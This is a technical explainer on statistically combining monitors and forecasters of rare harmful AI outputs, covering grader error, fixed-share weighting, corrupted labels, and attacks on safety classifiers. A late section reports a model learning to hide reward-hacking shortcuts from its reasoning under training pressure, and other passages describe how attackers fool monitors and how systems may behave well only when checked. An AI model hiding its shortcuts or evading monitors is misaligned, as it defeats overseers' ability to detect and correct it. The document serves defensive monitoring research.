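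When a grader misses most harm, correcting the observed rate for the grader's errors produces a noisy estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(s − f)², where s is the share of harmful outputs the grader flags and f is the share of harmless outputs it flags. If a grader finds only 20% of harmful outputs and has almost no false positives, this factor is 25, so the correction makes random errors in the observed rate five times as large. If the calibration set differs from real traffic, the correction can also magnify that difference.

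*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI judge used in production to check agents that handle customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the defects. With that sensitivity, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, although the paper presents this as a rough illustration. On one data set, the judge reported no defects, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result.

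For false positives, a second check is usually better than a formula. In the example with a million outputs, people could review the 110 that the grader marked and find the 10 that are harmful. This works only if the reviewers are much more accurate than the grader. Finding harms that the grader missed still requires random audits.

The observed rate also limits how many false positives there can be. The grader detected mentions of being tested in 2.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so its false positive rate for that category was at most about 2.2 per 100,000, much lower than that of the grader in the example. But all of those detections could still have been mistakes, so the count alone doesn't show that the behaviour occurred.

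### Labelled periods in AEGIS

The AEGIS experiment used GPT-4 to label every prompt, but Ghosh and colleagues don't expect that much feedback in practice and consider it infeasible to run every classifier on all traffic. They propose alternating between two phases, though they did not test this schedule. In an adaptation phase, all the classifiers run and every output gets a label until one classifier proves best. That classifier then runs alone for a much longer compliance phase, while a team monitors its performance on a dashboard.

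The schedule leaves long gaps between labelled periods. Suppose 1,000 labelled outputs alternate with 99,000 unlabelled ones. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, about 90% of labelled periods will contain no harmful outputs, so the classifier with the fewest false alarms will tend to score best. A wave of attacks lasting 5,000 outputs would overlap with a labelled period only about 6% of the time. The other classifiers aren't running during the compliance phase, so the team can't tell whether they would have disagreed.

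Spreading the same 1,000 labels randomly over all 100,000 outputs would put about 50 of them inside the wave. If a tenth of the outputs in the wave were harmful, graders would probably find about five. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi say that a method must choose randomly which outputs to label to guarantee anything for every possible sequence of outcomes. With a fixed schedule, all the harmful outputs could fall between the labelled periods.

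Random labelling doesn't have to take more computing time. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* describes a "lazy" version of the label-efficient method, which keeps using the same forecaster until the next label arrives. It has the same regret bound as the original method, as long as the outcomes don't depend on the method's earlier choices. All the classifiers would have to run on the 1% of outputs that are labelled, but only one would have to run on the rest.

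Some systems receive even less feedback, on only whether their own final decision was right. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for a system that can answer a query itself or pass it to one of a changing group of experts. Its upper bound on regret over T rounds grows with T^(2/3), or with √T when there is little noise.

### Comparing forecasters as labels arrive

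A developer who is paying for labels will want to stop as soon as one forecaster is clearly better. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because they require a sample size chosen in advance. If the developer runs such a test after every label and stops at the first significant result, the test will eventually show a significant difference even between two equally good forecasters.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) solves this problem with a measure of evidence called an *e-process*. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, such as "A's average score is at least as good as B's". If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected total is at most $1 whenever they stop, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can check the e-process after each label and stop at any time without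 weakening this guarantee.

The likelihood ratio from the 780,000-output example is a simple e-process. Each output multiplies the gambler's winnings by the probability the rival gave the outcome, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, this factor averages 1. A correct forecaster therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling behind a particular rival by 20 to 1.

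That test checks whether a forecaster is exactly right, which few are. Choe and Ramdas instead compare forecasters' average scores to date, without assuming that outcomes follow any fixed pattern. An earlier test by Henzi and Ziegel is also valid at any stopping time, but its hypothesis that one forecaster is better at every step is less useful, because rejecting it shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point.

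They tried their method on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing Brier scores for the website FiveThirtyEight and for Las Vegas betting odds. They set the threshold at 40 instead of 20 because either forecaster could turn out to be better. The betting odds scored better on average, with a clear trend from about the 10,000th game. Comparing forecasts of rare harms would take far longer, because one harmless output provides much less information than a baseball game, which is close to an even bet.

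The main method requires scores with a known maximum. The Brier score has one, but log loss has one only if forecasts must give every outcome at least some minimum probability. The method can also work with random audits if the developer divides each score difference by the chance that the output was checked. These scaled differences can be very large, which makes evidence accumulate more slowly.

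### When equal weights are better

Learned weights depend on the quality of the labels used to fit them, and a few harmful outputs are weak evidence of which monitor is best. Suppose two monitors each catch 60% of harmful outputs, and their misses are independent. In a sample with five harmful outputs, one monitor will catch at least two more than the other about a third of the time, but this difference is due to chance and doesn't justify giving that monitor more weight.

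Establishing that one monitor is better than another also takes many examples. If one catches 70% of harmful outputs and another catches 50%, it takes about 46 harmful outputs before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, finding that many means labelling about 460,000 randomly chosen outputs. With fewer than a few dozen confirmed harms, fixed equal weights are probably better for monitors of roughly similar quality. Equal weights are probably also better for rate forecasts when there are only one or two past releases to learn from, since the best forecaster for GPT-5.1 was the worst for GPT-5.2.

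Equal weights are a poor choice if one forecaster is far worse than the others, as C is. But a forecaster this bad is also easy to detect. Rejecting C takes about 4,500 random labels, and none of the labelled outputs has to be harmful. A developer with few labels can use them to remove forecasters that are clearly wrong, then give the rest equal weight.

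## When the system or its users change

Exponential weights depend on each forecaster's total loss since the start, so a forecaster with a good early record keeps its weight until newer losses outweigh the old ones. This works well if the system stays the same, but AI systems in public use usually change.

### What can change

The developer may replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions (the *system prompt*) or connect new tools. Williams and colleagues note that people's requests also shift with new applications, world events and seasonal habits, and that privacy updates can change which conversations are available for replay. The developer may also retrain a monitor or switch graders. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's results on Challenging Prompts because its graders had changed since the original safety report. A new grader can make an unchanged system look different, so it helps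 to run the old and new graders on the same outputs.

Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is deployed. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category's rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but the biggest changes came with new models. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its deployment. OpenAI also updated the system prompt during these deployments, so users may not have caused all of the variation. Chance may explain some of it too. If 200,000 conversations are spread over four weeks, a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 will appear only two or three times a week, and counts that small can easily double from one week to the next.

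Imperfect simulation caused the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Shifted traffic alone would have made the forecast for each category wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. The two kinds of error can also cancel. If shifted traffic doubled a forecast and the simulation halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

Shifted traffic had a limited effect, but the conversations used for the forecasts were only about six weeks older than GPT-5.4's own. Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold if a model suddenly gains new abilities or tools. They also suspect that replaying only the most recent conversations would have worked better than replaying conversations from a longer period.

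Changing traffic can also invalidate a monitor's guarantees. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags at most a chosen share of safe outputs. This guarantee assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the live traffic. For example, a monitor might wrongly flag 10% of safe conversations about computer security and 0.5% of other safe conversations. If security grows from 5% to 20% of safe traffic, the false alarm rate rises from about 1% to 2.4%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

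### Why exponential weights adapt slowly

Suppose that A, B and C start with equal weights, every output gets a correct label at once, and the first 50,000 outputs are harmless. The true rate then jumps to 1 in 1,000, which is C's forecast. C gave the 50,000 harmless outputs a total probability of about e^(−50), while B gave them e^(−5), so C is 45 behind B in log loss. At the new rate, it catches up by an average of

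0.001 × ln 10 − 0.0009 ≈ 0.0014

per output. C therefore needs about 32,000 more outputs, 32 of them harmful, to overtake B. For most of that time the combined forecast is close to B's 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. The delay is proportional to the length of the quiet period, so after 500,000 harmless outputs C would need about 320,000 more.

The guarantee that regret is at most ln N still holds. But it compares the combined forecast with the best single forecaster over the whole run, and no single forecaster was good both before and after the change.

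### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, set a harder benchmark, the best sequence of forecasters, such as A for the first 50,000 outputs and C from then on. Their *fixed-share* algorithm adds one step to exponential weights. After each update, every forecaster gives up a small share α of its weight, and the algorithm divides the total equally among all N forecasters:

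new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/N

This prevents any weight from falling to almost nothing. In the example, ordinary exponential weighting reduces C's weight to about 3 × 10⁻²² by the end of the quiet period. With α = 1 in 100,000, C's weight falls only to about 0.003, where its gains from sharing balance its losses. The table shows what happens next if harmful outputs arrive exactly 1,000 apart.

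| Time | Forecast with exponential weights | Forecast with fixed share | C's weight with fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50,000 harmless outputs | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 58,000 | 0.003 |
| First harmful output, 1,000 later | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 4,400 | 0.19 |
| Second harmful output, 2,000 later | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,350 | 0.72 |

With fixed share, C takes the lead after about 2,000 outputs instead of 32,000.

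Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, explain fixed share under log loss as Bayesian updating over all possible sequences of forecasters. A sequence over T outputs with k switches has a starting weight of at least

(1/N)^(k+1) × α^k × (1 − α)^(T−k−1)

The first factor is for choosing a forecaster k + 1 times, the second for switching k times, and the third for not switching the rest of the time. As with single forecasters, the regret is at most minus the logarithm of the starting weight:

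regret ≤ (k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))

In the example, with 82,000 outputs and one switch, this limit is 14.5. Ordinary exponential weights would have a loss about 50 higher than that of the sequence that switches from A to C.

The bound is lowest when α is about k/T, but nobody knows the number of switches in advance. Koolen and de Rooij also limit how much choosing the wrong share can add to the total log loss. If the best share for 100,000 outputs turns out to be 1 in 100,000, a share 100 times too high can add at most 94, while one 100 times too low can add at most 3.6. A share that is too low is therefore safer than one that is too high. In the example, a share of 1 in 10 million would still put C in the lead after about four harmful outputs.

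### Switching between safety classifiers in AEGIS

In AEGIS, Ghosh and colleagues perturbed the weights because plain exponential weights can favour a classifier for too long after it starts to perform badly. They report that the perturbed version does better when the classifiers' relative performance changes, but they show this only in graphs and don't say how large the improvement was. The graphed results for the perturbed version are averages over 20 trials.

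It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The text describes random perturbations, but the published formula adds the same constant, about 0.98, to every weight at each step. This would be a very strong form of fixed share. If each mistake has a loss of 1, it would eventually choose a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time only about 1.5 times as often as one that is wrong 30% of the time. Switching this easily would give up much of the benefit of knowing which classifier is best.

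### Guarantees over every interval

A low total loss over a year can hide a very bad week. *Adaptive regret* measures the combined forecast against the best forecaster within a particular interval. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, calculate the exact worst case for fixed share under log loss. For any interval of L outputs that doesn't begin with the very first one, it is

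ln N + ln(1/α) + (L − 1) ln(1/(1 − α(N − 1)/N))

For three forecasters, a share of 1 in 100,000 and an interval of 5,000 outputs, this is 12.6. If 5 of those outputs are harmful, A loses about 18 more than C, and B loses about 7 more. The guarantee therefore rules out following A for the whole interval, but it allows following B.

Adamskiy and colleagues also showed that two other methods for adapting to change are fixed share with a share that changes over time. One starts a new copy of exponential weights at every output and combines the copies. The other adds copies of each forecaster that abstain until a certain output. The researchers also proved that the worst-case adaptive regret of any algorithm is at least that of some version of fixed share, so no algorithm can improve on fixed share across all intervals. If the share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of outputs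 so far, the regret on an interval ending at output t is at most ln N + ln t, or 12.6 for three forecasters and 100,000 outputs.

These bounds, divided by the learning rate, also apply to other mixable losses, such as the Brier score. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) gives a similar guarantee for squared error, and *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) extends fixed share to gradual drift in the best forecast.

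Guarantees are weaker for losses that count mistakes. The bound for fixed share then depends on the length of the whole run, even for a short interval (*Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions*, 2019). With three forecasters and 100,000 outputs, the bound is around 1,100 mistakes before any constants, which is useless for an interval of 1,000 outputs. *Strongly adaptive* methods fix this by running separate learners on intervals of many lengths.

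### Discounting, moving windows and scarce harm

Another way to adapt is to give old losses less weight or drop them. *Discounting* multiplies every past loss by a number slightly below 1 after each output. If this number is 0.9999, a loss counts for 37% of its original value after 10,000 outputs. A *moving window* counts only the losses from the most recent outputs. In the example, discounting by 0.9999 would put C ahead of B after about 5,000 outputs, and a window of 10,000 outputs would do so after about 4,000.

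A shorter window adapts faster but contains fewer harmful outputs, so chance affects the weights more. The table assumes the true rate starts at B's 1 in 10,000 and then rises to C's 1 in 1,000.

| Window | Harmful outputs expected before the rise | How often C wrongly leads B before the rise | Outputs until C leads after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% of the time | about 1,000 |
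| 10,000 | 1 | 2% of the time | about 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 10 | almost never | about 33,000 |

Even with a window of 10,000, the weights mostly reflect noise before the rise. The window contains no harmful outputs 37% of the time, and A then has the most weight. The combined forecast is 1 in 28,000 when the window contains no harmful outputs and 1 in 1,700 when it contains four, although the true rate is 1 in 10,000 in both cases.

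Fixed share has a similar problem. The first harmful output in the example raised the forecast about 13-fold, to 1 in 4,400. This was a good response to a real change, but the algorithm would respond the same way to an isolated harmful output. If A were right all along, the forecast would jump falsely about once every 100,000 outputs.

The number of labels determines how long adaptation takes. A team that labels 1,000 random outputs a day would need two days to label the 2,000 outputs that fixed share requires, and about a month to label the 32,000 that exponential weights requires. It would need more than two years to collect the roughly 780,000 labels required to distinguish a rate of 2 per 100,000 from 1 per 100,000. OpenAI released the four models in the deployment simulation study within about seven months, so the system may change again before the team has enough labels to notice a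 small change in a rare harm.

### Combining several speeds of adaptation

A developer can use several windows instead of choosing one. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, treat Bayesian methods with different settings as forecasters and weight them by how well they predict. A developer could similarly calculate the combined forecast with windows of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 outputs, and use Bayesian updating to weight the three results. The total log loss would be at most ln 3, or 1.10, higher than with the best window. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) uses fixed share to choose a window for investments, and includes the cost of changing the weights.

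Jun and Ohn tested their approach on 3,000 artificial observations whose underlying pattern changed twice. Each of the 18 Bayesian methods learned from only the latest 250 observations. After both changes, the weights moved to more suitable methods and the error rose relatively little, even without a sharing step. But every observation in this test carried some information about the pattern. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, 250 outputs have only a 2.5% chance of including a harmful one, so a monitoring team shouldn't expect such a quick recovery.

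### Evidence from related behaviours

When cases are scarce, a developer can use a common behaviour to help forecast a rarer one. In 10,000 GPT-5.4 replies, the developer would expect about four cases of hate but only 0.5 cases of extremism, so a change in hate should be visible sooner. If the two rates rise and fall together, the developer can adjust the extremism forecast in proportion to the change in hate.

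The rates published by Williams and colleagues give this idea some support. Hate, harassment and extremism all rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. Scaling the previous extremism rate by the change in hate would have given a forecast of 0.9 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, when the actual rate was 0.8, and 1.8 for GPT-5.4, when it was 4.6. Assuming no change would have given 2.0 and 0.8. The scaled forecasts were closer both times, though the one for GPT-5.4 was still too low by a factor of 2.6.

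This may be partly luck. The nine content categories in the data can form 84 groups of three. If every category moved up or down at random, about one group would still move together across all three releases. Sexual content and sexual content involving minors sound closely related, but they moved in opposite directions in two of the three releases, as did violence and violent wrongdoing. A developer should therefore check that two behaviours have moved together in the past before using one to forecast the other.

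### Frequent warning signs

The developer can also watch for a common warning sign that tends to accompany the harm, such as a rise in monitor scores. If the sign appears in 1% of outputs and that rate then doubles, about 780 outputs are enough to favour the new rate by 20 to 1. Detecting a doubling in a harm with a rate of 1 per 100,000 would take about a thousand times as many. The developer can count some signs, such as monitor flags, without labels.

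But the link between the warning sign and the harm may change too. Challenging Prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, produce failures often enough to measure in percentages. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the hate prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, but the real rate of hate only halved. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. An attacker who knows which sign the team is watching may also be able to avoid triggering it. A change in a warning sign is therefore a good reason to label more outputs, but not enough to replace the harm forecast.

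### Resetting weights at known updates

The developer usually knows when it has changed the model, system prompt or tools, and can adjust the forecasters' weights then. Averaging each forecaster's old weight with an equal weight is a compromise between keeping the old weights and making them all equal, which would discard everything learned so far. Every forecaster keeps at least half its old weight, so if the change turns out not to matter, the reset adds at most ln 2 (about 0.69) to the total log loss.

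If the developer had done this after the 50,000 harmless outputs, C's weight would have risen to about 1/6. A single harmful output 1,000 outputs later would then have raised it to about 73%, even without fixed share. This is probably the easiest of the three responses to scarcity to apply, because it requires no extra labels and no assumption about which behaviours are related.

Many companies release a new model gradually, so the old and new models may run side by side. The confidence levels that V'yugin and Trunov used in forecasting electricity demand would suit this situation. A forecaster built for the old model could start at full confidence, and its level could fall as the new model takes over more of the traffic.

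Resets don't help with changes the developer doesn't know about, such as a new use that spreads among users. A statistical test for such changes could trigger a reset, and *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) builds one from fixed share. But a test that relies on confirmed harms is also delayed until they appear. If the rate of harmful outputs rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and graders label 1% of outputs at random, the system will produce an average of a million outputs before graders see a harmful one.

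## When outcomes, labels or forecasters are adversarial

Traffic can change for ordinary reasons, but an attacker changes it deliberately to find whatever the monitors handle worst. The regret bounds for exponential weights still hold, because they cover any sequence of outcomes and, as *Robust Online Learning* notes, any set of forecasters.

But a regret bound only compares the combined forecast with the best forecaster. Suppose an attacker finds a kind of request that fools all three of a developer's monitors, and each monitor gives 100 harmful outputs a 1 in 10,000 probability of being harmful. Each monitor's total log loss on these outputs is 921. Bayesian updating still guarantees a loss at most 1.10 higher than that, but a developer who blocks outputs when the combined forecast is above 10% would block none of them.

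### Inputs chosen to fool the monitors

A monitor's error rate on ordinary traffic averages over requests that weren't designed to fool it, but an attacker needs only one request that works. If a monitor misses 1% of the ways to phrase a harmful request, an attacker who tries 300 phrasings at random has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it.

A classifier can be accurate on ordinary prompts and still be vulnerable to attack. Ghosh and colleagues tested the AEGIS classifiers against an automated attack in which one AI model writes prompts and another judges whether they succeed. Before fine-tuning, NeMo 43B was more accurate than Llama Guard on 100 unmodified test prompts (93% compared with 87%), but the attack succeeded against it more often (89% of the time compared with 67%). After fine-tuning, NeMo was slightly less accurate than the Llama Guard versions on the unmodified prompts,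 but the attack never succeeded against it and still succeeded against Llama Guard 33% of the time. These success rates are all multiples of one ninth, so they may come from very few attacks. Even so, a developer who weighted the classifiers by their accuracy on the unmodified prompts would have given more weight to the more vulnerable one both before and after fine-tuning.

Random audits can reveal attacks that every monitor misses, because the attacker can't influence which outputs graders check. However, they take graders' time and are slow to find small attacks. If graders audit 1% of outputs, an attack that produces ten harmful outputs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the audit.

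Another defence is to make the choice of monitor unpredictable. AEGIS picks one classifier at random for each prompt, giving more weight to those with better records. Ghosh and colleagues say that perturbing these weights strengthens the system against attackers who can't tell which classifier it picked, but they leave testing this to future work. The published formula makes the choice less predictable only by making the weights more equal, so the system also relies more often on classifiers with worse records.

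Random choice also gives little protection against repeated attempts. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an attacker can fool only the first classifier, each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 99% of the time. Random choice gives no protection if the attacker can see which classifier was chosen before acting. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) calls interference "weak" if the attacker has to commit to it before the algorithm's random choice, and studies the harder "strong" case, where the attacker can decide after that choice.

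### Corrupted labels

Some labels may come from people the developer doesn't control, such as users who report harmful replies. If someone reports a harmless output as harmful, C's weight rises a hundredfold relative to A's, just as it would after a real harm. Each harmless output then lowers C's weight relative to A's by about 0.1%, so it takes about 4,650 of them to reverse the rise. One false report in every 4,650 outputs would therefore keep C's weight level with A's indefinitely, even if nothing harmful happened. If the developer reweights labels from a 1% audit, one false label counts as a hundred false labels.

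*Clipping* limits the damage by replacing any forecast below a chosen minimum with that minimum. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, a false report raises C's weight only tenfold relative to A's, and about 2,600 harmless outputs undo that increase. But clipping also makes A's and B's forecasts identical. If A is right, the combined forecast can never get close to the true rate, and clipping adds about 6.7 to A's log loss per 100,000 outputs. Clipping also weakens the evidence from real harms, because the algorithm has no way to distinguish true reports from false ones.

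Capping the loss is riskier than capping the forecast because it can reward dishonesty. Suppose the developer caps log loss at 7. A forecaster who believes that harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance expects to lose 0.0008 by reporting that probability and 0.0007 by forecasting zero. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* clips the observed feedback to limit the effect of any one corrupted observation, but honest observations in that setting never fall outside the clipped range, whereas a very large log loss can be genuine.

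Regret bounds can also take account of how much an attacker interferes. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, consider losses between 0 and 1 that follow a fixed distribution, and an attacker who alters the losses that the algorithm sees. Let Δ be the gap between the average losses of the best and second-best forecasters, and Z the total size of the alterations. With a learning rate of Δ/2, the expected regret, measured on the true losses, is at most

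4(ln N)/Δ + 4Z

For three forecasters, a gap of 0.1 and ten false labels, this bound is 84 for a run of any length. A version with a decreasing learning rate achieves a bound of the same order and doesn't require Δ or Z to be known.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on Z. Suppose one forecaster is always right and another always wrong, but the attacker makes them look equally good for the first Z outputs. The algorithm can only guess on those outputs, so it makes Z/2 mistakes on average.

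If the learning rate falls over time, the algorithm should recompute the weights from the forecasters' total losses, using the current rate. If it only multiplies the old weights by a factor for the latest loss, early false labels keep the large effect they had when the rate was high. Amir and colleagues show that regret can then grow with Z/Δ instead of Z.

For rare harms, the bound is too loose to be useful. If two monitors differ only on harmful outputs, and 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, the gap in their mistake rates can't exceed 1 in 10,000. The first term of the bound is then about 44,000 mistakes, even if nobody tampers with the labels.

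Measuring regret on the true losses makes sense for false labels, because the harm to users doesn't depend on what a grader wrote. If an attacker corrupts the forecasts themselves, the corrupted losses are the real ones. For that case, Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proves a regret bound of order

(ln N)/Δ + √(Z ln N/Δ)

With three forecasters, a gap of 0.1 and Z = 1,000, the second term is about 105 before constants, compared with 1,000 in Amir and colleagues' bound.

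A separate source of labels is a more direct defence. Reports of harm are rare, so a second grader can check all of them with little effort. Finding harms that a hostile grader marked as harmless takes much more work, because someone has to recheck a sample of all the harmless labels. Without a second label, flipped labels are hard to detect. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers an attacker who sees each true label before deciding whether to flip it, and a learner who can't ask for the same label twice. The learner needs an upper limit on the number of flips, which a monitoring team would rarely know.

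Ghosh and colleagues prefer labels from a human safety team to those from an AI judge, partly because AI judges make errors and may not follow a company's own policy. But the human annotators of the AEGIS training data agreed with each other only about 74% of the time, so two annotators will often need a third to settle a disagreement.

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) also gives a method for learning to combine forecasts without any labels. The method learns from past forecasts which combinations tend to occur, and prepares for the worst case consistent with the forecasters being calibrated. False labels can't affect it, but an attacker can by making the monitors miscalibrated. Its benchmark is also generally weaker than the best forecast available to someone who knows what evidence each forecaster has.

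### Hostile forecasters

An attacker might also gain control of a forecaster. In *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) study one honest forecaster and one malicious forecaster that can choose at each step whether to tell the truth. They prove that the malicious forecaster can cause extra losses by basing these choices on everything that has happened so far.

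Under log loss, Bayesian updating limits how much a malicious monitor can add to the total loss. Suppose a malicious monitor forecasts well until it has 99% of the weight and an honest one has 1%. The malicious monitor then gives a harmful output a 0% chance of being harmful, while the honest one gives it 50%. The combined forecast is 0.5%, and its loss on this output is 4.6 higher than the honest monitor's. This roughly cancels its earlier gain from the malicious monitor's accuracy, and the malicious monitor's weight falls to zero. The combined forecast's total loss stays within ln 2 of the honest monitor's, but the harmful output has already got through, and it may be the only one the attacker cared about.

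The median prevents this as long as fewer than half of the forecasters are hostile. A *trimmed* pool, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, protects against one hostile forecaster. Both also discard correct warnings from a minority. Suppose five honest monitors each have an independent 30% chance of recognising a new attack. At least one will recognise it 83% of the time, but a majority will do so only 16% of the time, and the median needs a majority. Both pools can therefore make it easier for a new attack to get through.

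### Strategic forecasters

A forecaster may misreport to gain influence, without wishing any harm. For example, a company might earn more if its monitor has a larger weight in the combined forecast. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) point out in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that the website FiveThirtyEight publishes scores for pollsters, and that these scores correlate with the pollsters' influence on the site's election forecasts.

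Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting her true belief, but this is not always the best way to get a high weight. Suppose a forecaster with 1% of the weight believes that an output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and all the others say 1 in 10,000. The table shows her weight after Bayesian updating.

| Her report | Weight if harmful | Weight if harmless | Expected weight |
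|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (honest) | 9.2% | 0.999% | 1.007% |
| 22 in 1,000 | 69% | 0.978% | 1.046% |

Her best report is about 22 times the probability she believes. She loses little by exaggerating if the output is harmless. If it is harmful, the others score so badly that she ends up with most of the weight. Freeman and colleagues give a similar example for the Brier score. If one forecaster believes the probability is 50% and at least two others report zero, a standard algorithm rewards her for reporting more than 50%.

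Their solution updates each weight as follows:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (forecaster's loss − average loss))

where the average uses the old weights. The rule works like a betting pool. Each forecaster stakes a fraction η of its weight, and those with a below-average loss take weight from the rest. The weights always add up to 1, so they never need rescaling, which is what made exaggeration pay. A forecaster can't change the others' losses, and its new weight falls in a straight line as its own loss rises. The report with the lowest expected loss therefore also gives the highest expected weight, so the rule is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that honesty is the best strategy.

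The regret bound has a short proof. The best forecaster's final weight is 1/N times the product of all its update factors, and it can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms and using the fact that ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x² for x up to 1/2 gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT

which is 2√(T ln N) for the best η. For three forecasters and 100,000 outputs, this is 663, compared with 234 for exponential weights. The loss must also have a maximum, so log loss requires clipping. With a minimum probability of 1 in a million, the largest loss is 13.8 and the bound becomes about 9,200. Bayesian updating has a bound of 1.10, but only relative to what the forecasters report, which may not be what they believe.

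Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest about American football, with 267 games per season. In their example, its regret was almost identical to the standard algorithm's, although exponential weights did better than both. Every algorithm received the same forecasts, so the test shows that the honest rule adds little regret there, but not how much people would have misreported under the other rules.

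The rule guarantees honesty only from forecasters who care about their weight at the next step. Those who plan further ahead can gain by misreporting, although the gains in the paper's examples are negligible. Freeman and colleagues also propose holding a lottery after each outcome, with better odds for better forecasts, and following the forecaster who has won most often. This method makes honesty optimal even for forecasters who plan ahead, but it did worse in the tests, and they could not prove a regret bound for it. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses that problem.

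A developer who can consult only one forecaster per output gets a weaker guarantee. The upper bound on regret for Freeman and colleagues' version of the rule then grows as T^(2/3), and *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proves a lower bound for the same version.

People who label AI outputs can be strategic too. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model labellers who each give a probability that one reply is better than another and want as much influence as possible. Averaging their answers has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, because accurate labellers never get more weight. The median does no better, and in this model labellers don't report honestly under it, because each tries to guess which answer will be the median.

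Hao and Duan instead multiply each labeller's weight by 1 minus a multiple of their average squared error. They prove that honesty is then optimal if influence is measured by a labeller's weight before rescaling. In practice, influence depends on a labeller's share of the total weight, and Freeman and colleagues give an example in which the same algorithm rewards exaggeration by increasing that share. Hao and Duan's simulations used randomly generated preferences, so they don't settle whether real labellers would be honest.

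### Systems that adapt to being monitored

Training can also remove the evidence that monitors rely on. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google analysed a training run in which the training feedback also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

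Over the same run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. A forecaster who relied on these terms would have predicted a large improvement when the behaviour was getting worse, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 3.2. Adding more monitors would not have helped if they all read the same reasoning.

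This run was small and did not produce a released model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the feedback on the reasoning probably caused the decline. Other models may differ in how easily they learn to leave things out of their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

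The best defence is a source of labels that doesn't depend on the AI system's reasoning, such as checking whether a program did what the user asked. This takes more work than searching the reasoning for suspicious phrases. The developer can also keep some monitors out of training entirely, though this gives up a useful training signal. Random audits help with a system that behaves well only when it expects a check, provided nothing in the conversation reveals which outputs graders will read.

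### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of harm can prevent the harm it predicts. If the developer blocks an agent's action because the forecast risk is high, the harm doesn't occur and the forecast looks wrong.

Suppose two monitors start with equal weights, and the developer blocks any output with a combined forecast of at least 10%. The first monitor gives each of a series of harmful outputs a 90% probability of harm, and the second gives each 1%. The developer records every blocked output as harmless and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem.

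| Output | First monitor's weight | Combined forecast | Decision | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 46% | Blocked | Harmless |
| 2 | 0.09 | 9% | Released | Harmful |
| 3 | 0.90 | 81% | Blocked | Harmless |
| 4 | 0.48 | 44% | Blocked | Harmless |
| 5 | 0.08 | 9% | Released | Harmful |

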